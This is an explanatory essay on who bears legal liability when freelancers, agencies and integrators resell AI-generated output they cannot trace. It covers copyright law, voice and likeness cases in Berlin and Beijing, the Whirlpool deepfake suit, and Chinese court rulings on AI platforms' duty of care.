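# Who Is Responsible When Freelancers, Agencies and Integrators Resell AI Output They Cannot Trace

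## How AI output reaches a client through someone who cannot see its origins

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Each system uses a model, a very large set of numbers that a company, the developer, has adjusted using examples of human work until the model produces similar material. This adjustment is called training. Training a leading model costs millions, so few organisations do it. Far more people sell what the models produce. For example, a designer sells a logo, an advertising agency sells a campaign, and a small software house sells an app that answers customers' questions.

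Freelancers, agencies and integrators are intermediaries who pass on AI output, or a service built on somebody else's model, to a client. If a logo turns out to copy a protected drawing, or an app gives dangerous advice, someone has to bear the loss. The intermediary is usually the easiest party to find, but often could not have known what went into the model. Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether the intermediary should pay regardless of fault, pay only if it was careless, or pass the loss on to the developer. Others would rather give everyone involved a duty to check, or leave the matter to contracts and insurance.

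### The chain

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, an article on American copyright law by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, divides the path from human work to AI output into eight stages. People write, draw, photograph and program. Their works become computer files, and someone gathers the files into a training dataset. A developer trains a base model on the dataset, and the same firm or a different one may then train it further for a narrower job ("fine-tuning"). Someone publishes the model for download or runs it as a service. Most users see only the next stage, generation, in which they type a request (the "prompt") and receive an output. The eighth stage, alignment, adjusts the model further based on how people rate its outputs, and it can continue after the model is released.

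Different organisations often handle different stages of producing AI output. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image model, trained it on datasets that a non-profit called LAION had compiled. Another company, the host, often comes between the developer and the intermediary. It runs the model on its own machines and charges for access. Cobbe, Veale and Singh noted in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that Amazon and Microsoft were already hosting other developers' models alongside their own.

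The intermediary passes AI output to a client, and it sometimes harms someone beyond the client. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call that person the recipient, meaning someone who is affected by the AI's action but had no part in producing it. In a copyright dispute, the injured party can be at both ends of the chain, since an illustrator whose drawing went into the dataset may also find a near copy of it in a client's brochure.

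A freelancer usually subscribes to a finished service, types prompts, picks a result, perhaps retouches it, and sells the file. An agency may do the same in-house, but it also buys from freelancers, and then it is a step further from the model and depends on what they choose to mention. An integrator gets involved before output is generated, at deployment and sometimes at fine-tuning. It connects a bought or downloaded model to its own software and sells the result. Cobbe and colleagues cite exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackaged a text model from OpenAI. A designer can check an image before delivering it, but an integrator's product keeps generating output after the sale, and nobody at the firm reads most of it before a user acts on it.

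A straight chain is a simplified picture of how AI is supplied. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, with loops where customers' data flows back to improve a supplier's model. The map leaves out private deals and the small jobs that freelancers do for agencies, which aren't reported in the news.

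### Two meanings of provenance

Training provenance is where a model's training data came from and on what legal basis the developer used it. Output provenance is which tool made a particular image, text or program, when, and how people edited it afterwards. Either can be known without the other. For example, a freelancer who keeps her prompts and drafts can show how she made a logo without knowing whether the model was trained on pirated drawings.

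What a model was trained on and how a particular output was made matter in different disputes. In the United States, a copyright owner has to prove actual copying as well as substantial similarity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that evidence of training on the work might show access to it, which is a common way to prove copying. So a claim against a designer who had never seen the original may depend on a fact that only the developer knows. Whether the client owns any copyright in the output depends on how much a person contributed, and a record of how the output was made is the useful evidence for that.

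The origin of AI output can matter even when nobody disputes its ownership. In November 2025 the organisers of the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified novels by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because the covers were AI-made. Neither novelist had commissioned her cover, and the covers predated the rule, as the blog SmarterArticles recounts in *A Trailer, a Cover, a Voice* (2026). The organisers reinstated both books in December.

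Intermediaries usually have neither kind, and the most obvious reason is that developers are secretive. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers out of 100 for openness. The thirteen companies it scored averaged 41, down 17 points in a year, and tended to do badly on training data, including its copyright status and licences. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, shared the lowest score, 14. Downloading a model instead of renting it does not solve the problem, since DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models for download and scored 32 and 26.

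The developer may not know the origins either. Lee and colleagues note that there is no efficient way to establish exactly what is in datasets of this size, and that many have no record of where each item came from. A dataset's licence proves little about the works inside it. The Pile, a text dataset, came out under a permissive software licence but contained a large collection of books from a torrent service. Authors suing Meta made that collection central to their complaint.

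Intermediaries also tend to use a model only through an interface, without access to the model itself and often without any account of how the developer trained or tested it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain that a model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the output cannot be traced to particular training examples and does not show whose model produced it. Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify the tool, could help show whose model was used, but Hopkins and colleagues still considered them an unsolved problem. An agency that receives a finished file from a freelancer knows even less, since it never saw the request.

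AI output can also pass through several suppliers before it reaches a client. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 under its own name. It had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, under a commercial licence arranged through the hosting firm Fireworks. The launch announcement mentioned none of this. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer found the name of the base model within hours by rerouting Cursor's network traffic through a debugging program; The Decoder, in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), credits Kimi's own staff with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder called the omission "a miss", and the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K2.5 as the base. A freelance programmer who sold a client code from Composer 2 on the morning of the launch would have known about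 Cursor but not Moonshot AI or Fireworks.

Each firm can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that users normally never see. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, describes how each organisation in the chain can read only its own prompts, although all of the prompts affect the output.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a particular firm cannot see. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but beyond that it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. The horizon depends on the firm's position in the chain and often lies just beyond the firm's own contracts. For example, an agency knows its freelancer and may know which image service she uses, but it is unlikely to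 know where the service's developer got its pictures.

A developer who sells access to a general-purpose model also does not know when a customer has turned it into a medical app, and the app's maker does not know the model's weak points. Judging whether the app is safe takes both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm in the chain has enough of both. Reed and colleagues came to the same view three years later and explain why warnings do not reach the firms that need them. Firms keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when components from different firms are combined, so nobody could have warned of them in advance.

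These arguments rest on the structure of the chains and the law around them. Neither group surveyed intermediaries about how far they can see, and the Cursor episode suggests that a technically able outsider can sometimes see further than a contract would allow.

How far companies can see along the supply chain also depends partly on commercial choices. IBM scored 95 on the Stanford index, so a developer can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers who use standard contracts to keep control over their services while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with them. A law that required disclosure could let companies see further, though it could not recover records that a developer never kept.

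### What can go wrong

Clients and outsiders can suffer five kinds of loss from output that reaches them this way.

- The output infringes copyright. Fictional characters are a particular danger because they sometimes have protection of their own, apart from the film or book they come from. Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney over images of characters from the *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and *Minions* films.
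- The output imitates a real person's voice or likeness. According to the Congressional Research Service, a song in a singer's simulated voice might infringe no copyright if it copies no particular song. It could still break federal trademark law or a state's right of publicity, which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity.
- The content is false. A brochure contains an invented statistic, or an article accuses the wrong person.
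- The software is defective. It crashes, leaks data or gives instructions that injure someone.
- The client is left without exclusive rights, because purely AI-made work may have no copyright at all.

It is easy to overlook that a work lacks copyright, since no outsider complains about it. American courts require a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said an AI program had made autonomously; a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office goes further and holds that writing prompts does not give a person enough control to count as the author, at least with the technology generally available. People can still claim what they add themselves, such as creative changes or the arrangement of the material, and the office has registered hundreds of works on that basis. Its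 position on prompts is not final, because the maker of one rejected image has sued the office.

Clients may buy exclusive rights that they cannot enforce. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One*, imagines an agency that sells exclusive rights to an illustration, which a competitor then copies for its own campaign. If the model did most of the drawing, the exclusivity clause binds the agency but does not stop the competitor. Even if a person contributed enough to earn a copyright, the client may not hold it. SmarterArticles points out that in both the United States and Britain a freelancer normally keeps the copyright until she assigns it in writing, whatever the client has paid.

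### Two invented cases and five legal terms

In a hypothetical case, a freelancer makes a mascot with AI and sells it to an agency for €400. The agency bills its client €8,000. The mascot resembles a protected character, and the character's owner claims €40,000, a hundred times what the freelancer earned. Only the AI's developer could know whether the character was in the training data, and even the developer might not.

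In another invented case, a small integrator builds a medication-reminder app on a model it bought and sells the app. The app tells a user to take the wrong dose, which injures them. The error may have come from the model, the integrator's code or prompts, or the way they fit together. The integrator can inspect only its own code and prompts.

Arguments over such cases turn on a handful of legal terms.

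- Strict liability is liability that does not depend on carelessness or knowledge. Under such a rule the freelancer would owe the money even if she had never heard of the character.
- Fault liability requires carelessness or intent. The injured user would have to show, for instance, that the integrator skipped a test that a competent firm would have run.
- A due diligence duty is a legal duty to look for risks in one's supply chain, act on them and keep records. A firm can breach it without anyone coming to harm.
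- Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a claim to recover the money from another party in the chain, as when the agency pays the character's owner and then turns to the freelancer. Hopkins and colleagues use the word differently, for any step that halts a harm.
- An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. It exists only if someone agreed to it, and a promise that covers copyright claims is no help to the integrator when a user is injured.

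## The view that whoever sells the output answers for it

The simplest rule is strict liability at the point of sale, under which the intermediary who sold the output compensates anyone the output injures, regardless of what the intermediary knew.

The case for the rule starts with the seller's choices. The designer chose to use an image generator, probably saved hours of drawing, and charged for the result. The illustrator whose character turns up in the brochure had no say in that choice and earned nothing from it. If neither is to blame but one of them has to lose money, it seems fairer that the designer should, because she took the risk and kept the fee.

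The seller is also easy to find. An illustrator who spots her character in a brochure can read the client's name on it, and the client knows which agency it paid. But she cannot tell from the picture which model made it. If she had to identify the developer before making a claim, she would have to trace the picture with less information than the agency, which cannot trace it either.

If sellers were liable only for problems they knew about, they would also benefit from not asking questions. An agency that has to pay either way has a reason to ask its freelancers which tools they use.

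AI developers are among those who argue that whoever sells the output is responsible for it. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use ChatGPT in a way that infringes anyone's rights, and business customers must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over their use of ChatGPT or its output, according to National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026). OpenAI also told a Munich court, in a case brought by the German music society GEMA, that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, but the court disagreed. People whose work or voice has turned up in AI output also argue that the seller is responsible when they sue whoever published it. But developers want the seller to pay instead of them, while an injured person is usually happy for both to be liable.

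### What a copyright owner has to prove

Copyright law provides the strongest legal support for this view. In the United States, an owner generally has to register the copyright before suing, and then prove actual copying and substantial similarity.

Actual copying matters because two people can draw the same cartoon fox by coincidence, in which case the second has not infringed the first's copyright. For the mascot's owner, training records may be the best evidence of copying.

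In the United States, a freelancer may be liable for copying even if she never saw the original. In *Pye v. Mitchell* (1978), a federal appeals court said that a person may be liable for copying from a third party who had copied from the owner. National Law Review suggests that the same reasoning could cover someone who prompts a model trained on the work. If the work was never in the training data, however, the likeness may be a coincidence and the claim should fail.

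Substantial similarity is harder to define, and the Congressional Research Service lists several versions of the test. Some courts compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works, and others ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would fail to tell them apart. Courts also weigh how much the defendant took and how important that part was to the original. Copyright does not protect an artist's general style, so a mascot in the style of a famous illustrator is safer than one that resembles a particular character.

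Copyright owners have so far had better evidence from text than from pictures. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, observed that visual artists had struggled to show similarity, while authors could point to passages that models had reproduced almost word for word. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim by a group of authors that ChatGPT's output infringed their books. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) adds that he found the authors had adequately alleged actual copying. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, and the defendants were OpenAI and Microsoft, not anyone who had used the output.

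Neither part of the test requires knowledge. A person can infringe without realising it, even by copying subconsciously, but she must have done the copying. Lawyers call this requirement volition. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about recording television programmes on a cable company's machines, a federal appeals court said the volition comes from the person who presses the button, not the owner of the machine.

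A freelancer who prompts a model may be less clearly liable than someone who presses the button on a photocopier, because a prompt is a much looser instruction. Geddes gives the example of a user who asks for "a male superhero" and gets Captain America. That user may not be liable, because the picture owes more to how the developer built the model than to the request. The US Copyright Office compares a person who writes prompts to a client who gives an artist general directions, so it denies that prompts alone make her an author. National Law Review suggests that a person with too little control to be an author may also lack the volition to be an infringer.

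The parallel is weaker than it looks, because someone who photocopies a novel infringes without being the author of anything. More importantly, copyright owners have exclusive rights over distributing copies as well as making them, so a shopkeeper who unknowingly sells pirated books infringes even though someone else printed them. A freelancer who sends an infringing logo to an agency likewise acts deliberately in sending it, whoever or whatever drew it. Volition is therefore a better defence for someone who generates a picture and keeps it than for someone who sells it.

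It is still largely a guess how courts would rule on this. In March 2026 American courts had yet to decide directly whether a person who merely prompts an AI system is liable for infringing output, according to National Law Review. One case has come close since then. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, sued the publisher Hachette in June 2025, alleging that it had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels that closely mimicked designs he had created for her, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims for now because Santora had not shown substantial similarity, as Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports. The dismissal did not depend on whether using AI without knowing its sources is an excuse, and there is no known American ruling against someone who only used or resold AI output.

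### What innocence is worth

An infringer's innocence can reduce the damages owed. Under section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act, an owner who registered the copyright in time can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The court sets a sum for each work infringed, however many copies the infringer made.

| The infringer's state of mind | Statutory damages per work |
|---|---|
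| Ordinary case | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful infringement, which the owner must prove | up to $150,000 |
| Unaware, with no reason to believe it was infringement, which the infringer must prove | the court may go as low as $200 |

The judge decides whether to grant the reduction, and sometimes it is unavailable. If the owner put a copyright notice on published copies to which the infringer had access, the court normally gives no weight to a plea of innocence. Whitney Harper was a teenager when she shared 37 songs online, and she said she had not understood that this was infringement. A trial judge set damages at $200 a song, but in 2010 a federal appeals court raised the figure to $750 because the record companies had printed notices on the CDs sold in shops. A freelancer whose logo resembles a character from a well-known film could lose the reduction for the same reason.

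An owner can also claim her actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying instead of statutory damages, and innocence does not reduce that award. A careful freelancer should still keep her prompts, since they can show that she never asked for the protected work. They may help her on volition and on the amount, but under this view she still has to pay.

### The Berlin voice judgment

The clearest decision against someone who thought buying an AI output gave them the right to use it comes from Germany. Manfred Lehmann is the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. The operator of a YouTube channel with 190,000 subscribers used an AI-generated voice that sounded like Lehmann's to narrate two satirical videos about the German government. Both videos ended by directing viewers to the operator's online shop, which sold T-shirts with slogans such as "woke zero". Some viewers named Lehmann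 in the comments.

Lehmann's lawyer wrote to the operator in September 2023. The operator promised to stop but refused to pay €2,000 for each video, so Lehmann sued. The operator said that he had simply chosen a heroic-sounding voice from those the software suggested. He argued that he had the right to use it because it was synthetic and he had "purchased" it. He added that the videos were satire and not commercial.

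LG Berlin II (2025), one of the city's regional courts, rejected all of this on 20 August 2025, in case 2 O 202/24. German law protects a person's voice as part of a general right of personality. The judges treated the AI voice as they would a human impersonator, citing a 1989 ruling from Hamburg about an imitation of a dead comedian. The deciding point was that a significant part of the audience would think the man who dubs Willis had agreed to narrate the videos. Paying the software company did not give the operator permission to use the voice, because nobody had shown that Lehmann had allowed that company to clone it and pass it on.

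The satire defence failed because the jokes were about the government, while the voice was there to attract viewers and, through them, customers for the shop. The judges also noted that the videos did not label the voice as AI-generated.

Lehmann received €4,000, or €2,000 a video. The figure came from an agent who had booked him for years and testified that fees for an advertisement with pictures started at about €1,800 for limited use. The judges thought €2,000 reasonable given the size of the channel and the lack of a time limit on the use. They could not award more because he had not asked for more.

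The case is useful to this view because the payment did not depend on fault. The judges based it on unjust enrichment under section 812 of the German Civil Code, which requires a person who has gained something at another's expense without a legal ground to give back its value. Only Lehmann could license his voice, so by using it without paying, the operator saved a fee he would otherwise have owed, as the law firm Härting explains. The payment returns that value to Lehmann rather than punishing the operator or compensating for harm, so it is owed even after an honest mistake. The judges therefore asked what fee reasonable parties would have agreed.

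The judges considered fault only when deciding whether Lehmann could recover €1,155.80 in lawyers' costs. For that he needed a claim for damages under section 823, which requires carelessness or intent. They held that the operator had been careless because he could have recognised that using the voice was unlawful. The main award did not depend on that finding.

That finding limits how far the case reaches. The operator had picked one of the best-known voices in German cinema, and the court described the resemblance as deliberately created. A freelancer who buys a bland narrator's voice, unaware that it is a clone of a little-known actor, could argue that few listeners would recognise the actor. The ruling is also a first-instance decision, as The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* points out, so other courts may not follow it. In 2024,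 a Beijing court took a different approach and did not require businesses that had dealt in a cloned voice without fault to pay damages.

The Berlin approach is fairly lenient toward innocent sellers, though. The operator owed a market fee, regardless of how much the videos might have damaged Lehmann's reputation. A freelancer who had charged €400 for a voice-over could still lose money, but the amount she owed would bear some relation to what she had used.

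### Suing the client and the agency together

On the day of the Berlin judgment, DeAndrea Salvador, a North Carolina state senator, sued both a client and its advertising agencies. DM9, an agency in São Paulo, had used footage of her 2018 TED talk about energy costs for low-income families in "Efficient Way to Pay", a campaign for Consul, a Brazilian appliance brand owned by Whirlpool. Salvador says DM9 used AI to alter her voice and the pictures so that she appeared to endorse the products. The campaign won a Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2025 but lost it after the manipulation came to light.

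Her complaint names Whirlpool, the advertising group Omnicom and its subsidiary DDB. Route Fifty's *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign* (2025) and other reports also list DM9, part of the DDB network, but Courthouse News' *North Carolina state senator sues over AI-manipulated ad* (2025) does not. She claims misappropriation of her likeness, unfair trade practices, defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute.

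Ignorance is a better defence to some of these claims than to others. A false endorsement can mislead the public whatever the advertiser intended, so an advertiser that trusted its agency may still be liable. Defamation of a public official, however, requires proof that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This difference matters most for Whirlpool. DM9's chief executive, Pipo Calazans, apologised and stressed that the brand had no role in the errors, according to Campaign India's *DM9's Cannes controversy deepens*. If that is right, Whirlpool is in roughly the same position as the client in the mascot case, having received something it did not make and did not know was doctored. DM9 knew what it had done to the footage, so it is a poor example of an innocent intermediary.

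No court has ruled on these questions. Whirlpool and Omnicom asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Salvador's reputation had suffered no harm and that the video was never broadcast in Brazil, as Newser's *Lawmaker Suing Whirlpool After Ad Used Deepfake* reports. They also say that a North Carolina court has no authority over them, because neither is headquartered there and the advertisement was aimed at Brazilians. In the latest reported ruling, from May 2026, Judge Kenneth Bell let Salvador's lawyers request certain records and question up to five witnesses about whether the court has that authority. He refused to let her add detail to her complaint and left the motion to dismiss undecided, according to Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted report that draws on *The Charlotte Observer*. Salvador has said she may also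 take the case abroad, according to Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025).

A seller that is easy to find can still be hard to sue if it is in another country. The first months of Salvador's case have been about whether she filed it in the right place.

### Blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover a developer, an integrator that adapts a model and a freelancer who prompts one.

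A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault, so the law does not impose strict liability for AI, although people sometimes describe it that way. The integrator whose medication app told a user to take the wrong dose could not tell a Californian court that the model had acted on its own, but it could argue that the developer had supplied a faulty model and that no reasonable test would have found the error. The law makes sellers answer for AI as they would for any other tool, but does not settle how much they owe. Someone who thinks sellers should always pay would need a stricter law.

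### The mascot, and the people who could not have known

In the mascot case, the character's owner wants €40,000. On this view, the freelancer and the agency both answer for the mascot because they sold it, regardless of what they knew. The client may also be liable if it printed the mascot on its packaging, since that makes new copies.

If American law applied, the owner would still have to prove copying and similarity. The demand is above the $30,000 ceiling for one work in an ordinary case, so to get the full amount the owner would also need to prove wilful infringement, or actual losses and profits on that scale. A freelancer who convinced the judge that she had no reason to suspect infringement would still be liable, but might owe as little as $200.

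Critics object that this rule punishes sellers for something they could not have known. The usual reply is that strict liability only settles who pays first. The agency pays the owner, who has done nothing wrong and should not have to wait while others argue. The agency then has a claim for recourse against the freelancer, who may have one against the developer. The loss moves back towards whoever caused it, and the people who chose to do business with each other bear the cost of sorting it out.

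The reply works only if each of those claims is worth something, which depends on contracts and on who has money. Under OpenAI's terms for businesses, a customer that has paid a claim over ChatGPT's output may find that it promised to protect OpenAI. Developers are also trying to limit what they owe to rights holders. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which internet providers are liable for their customers' copyright infringement. Midjourney then relied on that decision in asking a Californian court to cut back the film studios' case against it. The studios replied that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. If Midjourney's reading prevails, a developer may be able to say that the user infringed and that it is not responsible for the user. The freelancer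 would then pay first and quite possibly be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

Rights holders do not seem eager to collect from freelancers anyway. Geddes notes that it often makes financial sense to sue a wealthy technology company, as the film studios did when they sued Sony over video recorders rather than the people who taped programmes at home. According to the Congressional Research Service, owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, generally over training. In the mascot case, the owner's lawyers would probably write to the client or the agency before they wrote to a designer who had earned €400, and she would hear about the claim when the agency asked for its money back.

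## The view that a seller answers only for carelessness

Strict liability treats a careful freelancer and a reckless one almost alike. Suppose one designer asks an image generator for a mouse "like Mickey" and sells the result without checking it. Another describes a character of her own, runs the result through an image search, keeps her drafts, and sells a mascot that happens to resemble a drawing in a small-press comic that nobody has put online. In the United States, the second designer might owe lower statutory damages, but she would still be liable. Supporters of fault liability think she should owe no damages, because a careful person in her place would have made the same checks and found nothing wrong.

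A designer who is billed €40,000 after skipping an easy check can make that check next time, but one who made every sensible check can learn nothing from the bill, except perhaps to give up AI or charge all her clients for a risk she cannot measure. It also seems harsh to make her pay a hundred times her fee when she did nothing wrong. The main difficulty with this view is that the owner of the character did nothing wrong either.

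Fault liability does not have to reward sellers for asking no questions, because a seller is careless if she should have known about a problem, whether or not she did. An agency could be liable because it never asks its freelancers which tools they use.

More than half of American states already protect shops in a similar way, through some kind of innocent-seller defence. Under the "sealed container" rule in the North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 99B-2*, buyers generally cannot bring a product liability claim against a shop that sold them goods in a sealed package, or that had no reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods and find the defect. Tobacco Law Blog's *North Carolina Court Affirms Sealed Container Defense in Vape Battery Malfunction Case* (2026) describes a claim against a retailer, MadVapes, over a faulty battery. MadVapes won even though it knew that lithium-ion batteries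 can be dangerous, because no reasonable inspection would have revealed this battery's defect.

These laws concern goods that injure people, not copyright or voices, but the same reasoning applies to a freelancer. She may know that image generators sometimes copy protected work without being able to tell that a particular picture is a copy. The reasoning fits an integrator less well because an integrator, unlike a shop that resells a battery unchanged, writes code and prompts around the model and can build in safeguards.

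Under fault liability, whether a seller is liable depends largely on what a careful seller would have checked. Chinese courts have had to decide this in several AI cases since 2024.

### Five companies and one cloned voice

Yin, a Chinese dubbing artist, found that videos in several popular apps used Yin's voice without permission. The voice came from a text-to-speech product. Yin sued five companies that had helped bring the product to market, and the Beijing Internet Court ruled on 23 April 2024. The table follows the court's summary in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases.

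| Company | Part in the chain | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Had hired Yin to make recordings, owned the copyright in them and gave the audio to the software company | No | Yes |
| Software company | Made the AI voice from one of the recordings and sold it | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud host | Ran the platform on which the software company sold the voice | No | No |
| Purchasing agent | Ordered the voice for the app company | No | No |
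| App company | Offered the voice to its own users through an interface | Yes | No |

The media company and the software company together had to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Yin had asked for 600,000, according to an informal summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The media company argued that it owned the recordings, but the judges held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. The software company had an agreement with the media company but no consent from Yin, so it was at fault too.

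The app company did not know that the voice was unauthorised. According to WIPO's summary, it had bought the product at a reasonable price and reasonably relied on the seller having permission. It was therefore not at fault and owed no damages, but it still had to apologise in writing. A year later, the Berlin court that ruled on Manfred Lehmann's voice made a buyer pay a licence fee regardless of fault.

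Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, writes that the cloud host and the purchasing agent were not liable. The court's summary confirms that neither was at fault or had to pay or apologise. However, National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court, which chose the case in May 2025 as an example for lower courts, wrote that all five companies had infringed Yin's rights. The host and the agent had infringed, but they faced no order because they were not at fault. Marks & Clerk also says that the media company had to apologise, which the court's summary contradicts.

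Asking more questions might not have helped the app company. If it had asked the software company for proof of its rights, it could have received a genuine agreement with the owner of the recording. The problem was a point of law that the court had not yet decided. Buyers have less excuse now, and Marks & Clerk advises companies to get the speaker's explicit consent to AI use as well as permission to use the recording. Reasonable care can therefore require more as courts publish their decisions.

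The same court was stricter with an online shop that sold books on parenting. The shop had hired an influencer, whose videos combined footage of Li, a well-known speaker on education, with an AI voice very like Li's. The shop had not made the videos, but the judges held it jointly liable with the influencer because it had commissioned the promotion, profited from it, and had the power to review the videos under the platform's rules. Li's face and voice were so prominent that the shop should have asked whether Li had agreed. A brand in Whirlpool's position could have asked the same question about an advertisement in which a real senator seems to praise its products.

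### A website with somebody else's model

The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ruled against an integrator two months before the Beijing judgment. The defendant ran a website where users could chat with an AI and generate pictures. It had not built the image model but reached it through another company's interface. When the Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, asked the site for pictures of the character, the site produced recognisable copies. The operator argued that its supplier was responsible, but on 8 February 2024 the court rejected that argument. It ordered the operator to block such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the licensee had sought.

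Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that the operator owed compensation because it was at fault. China's interim rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set out much of what it should have done. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, which works from an English translation of the judgment, describes four failings:

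- Rights holders had no easy way to complain.
- The site did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and had no terms of service that mentioned the risk.
- The site did not label its pictures as AI-generated.
- The filter came late and leaked. Once the lawsuit arrived, the operator blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series.

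The operator could have taken all four precautions without knowing anything about the training data. This helps reconcile the case with the Beijing judgment, where the app company had also used another firm's product through an interface. Almost anyone in China would recognise Ultraman, but few people at the app company could have recognised Yin's voice as unlicensed.

The list is less convincing as an account of what would have prevented the harm. A warning might have deterred a few users, and a label would have told people that a picture was not official, but neither would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman. A good filter or a quick response to complaints could have. To some extent the judges were checking whether the operator had followed the regulations, which is easier than working out whether better conduct would have prevented the harm.

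The low award suggests they did not think the operator very blameworthy. They took into account that the operator had tried to block the pictures and that only paying members could get them. They also said it would be unwise to overburden service providers while the industry was young.

### What a platform should have noticed

A platform in Hangzhou let users train small add-ons, called LoRA models, that make an image model draw one subject consistently. Some users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and shared the resulting add-on, and others used it to make more pictures of him. The platform said that it only hosted users' uploads, so it should be covered by China's "safe harbour" rule, which protects hosts that do not know about an infringement.

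On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court agreed that the platform did not have to check every upload in advance and would be liable only if it was at fault. But the judges held that it should have known about the Ultraman add-on. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, they weighed four things:

- The platform adapted open-source models for its users and earned membership fees from the service, so it owed more care than the models' developers.
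- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's homepage and in its recommended categories.
- A model normally gives unpredictable results, but this add-on reliably produced Ultraman, and anyone could reuse it.
- The platform had taken no reasonable steps to prevent infringement.

The platform had to delete the pictures and the add-on and pay 30,000 yuan, again out of 300,000 claimed. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that an appeal court upheld the result on 30 December 2024.

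The judges counted it against the platform that its terms said it would not review what users uploaded, so a seller cannot protect itself just by announcing that it will not look. They also treated the blocking that the platform introduced after the lawsuit as proof that it could have acted earlier, whereas in Guangzhou similar late measures had helped to reduce the award.

A platform can also avoid liability. In November 2025 a Shanghai district court held a user liable for training and publishing an add-on that drew Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series, but did not hold the platform liable. *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a summary of the case, reports that the platform had put up notices for users, set up a complaints and review process, removed the infringing models promptly, improved its screening and passed on the owner's notices. If the platform had lost despite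 taking these steps, fault liability for AI platforms would have looked much like strict liability.

### What careful sellers do

The Chinese cases give a fairly practical idea of reasonable care.

- Pay a normal price and get proof of authorisation. A suspiciously cheap voice or picture is a warning in itself. After the Beijing judgment, proof for a cloned voice should include the speaker's own consent.
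- Ask about anyone or anything recognisable. The parenting bookshop lost because it did not ask whether a well-known person had agreed.
- Give rights holders an easy way to complain, and act on what they report.
- Warn users about infringement and label AI output.
- Filter out requests for well-known characters, including their other names.

Freelancers and agencies can do the first two, while the rest mostly suit an integrator whose product keeps generating output after the sale. A freelancer who delivers one logo has no users to warn and no requests to filter. Most defendants in these cases were companies running online services, so what a court would expect of a freelancer is partly guesswork.

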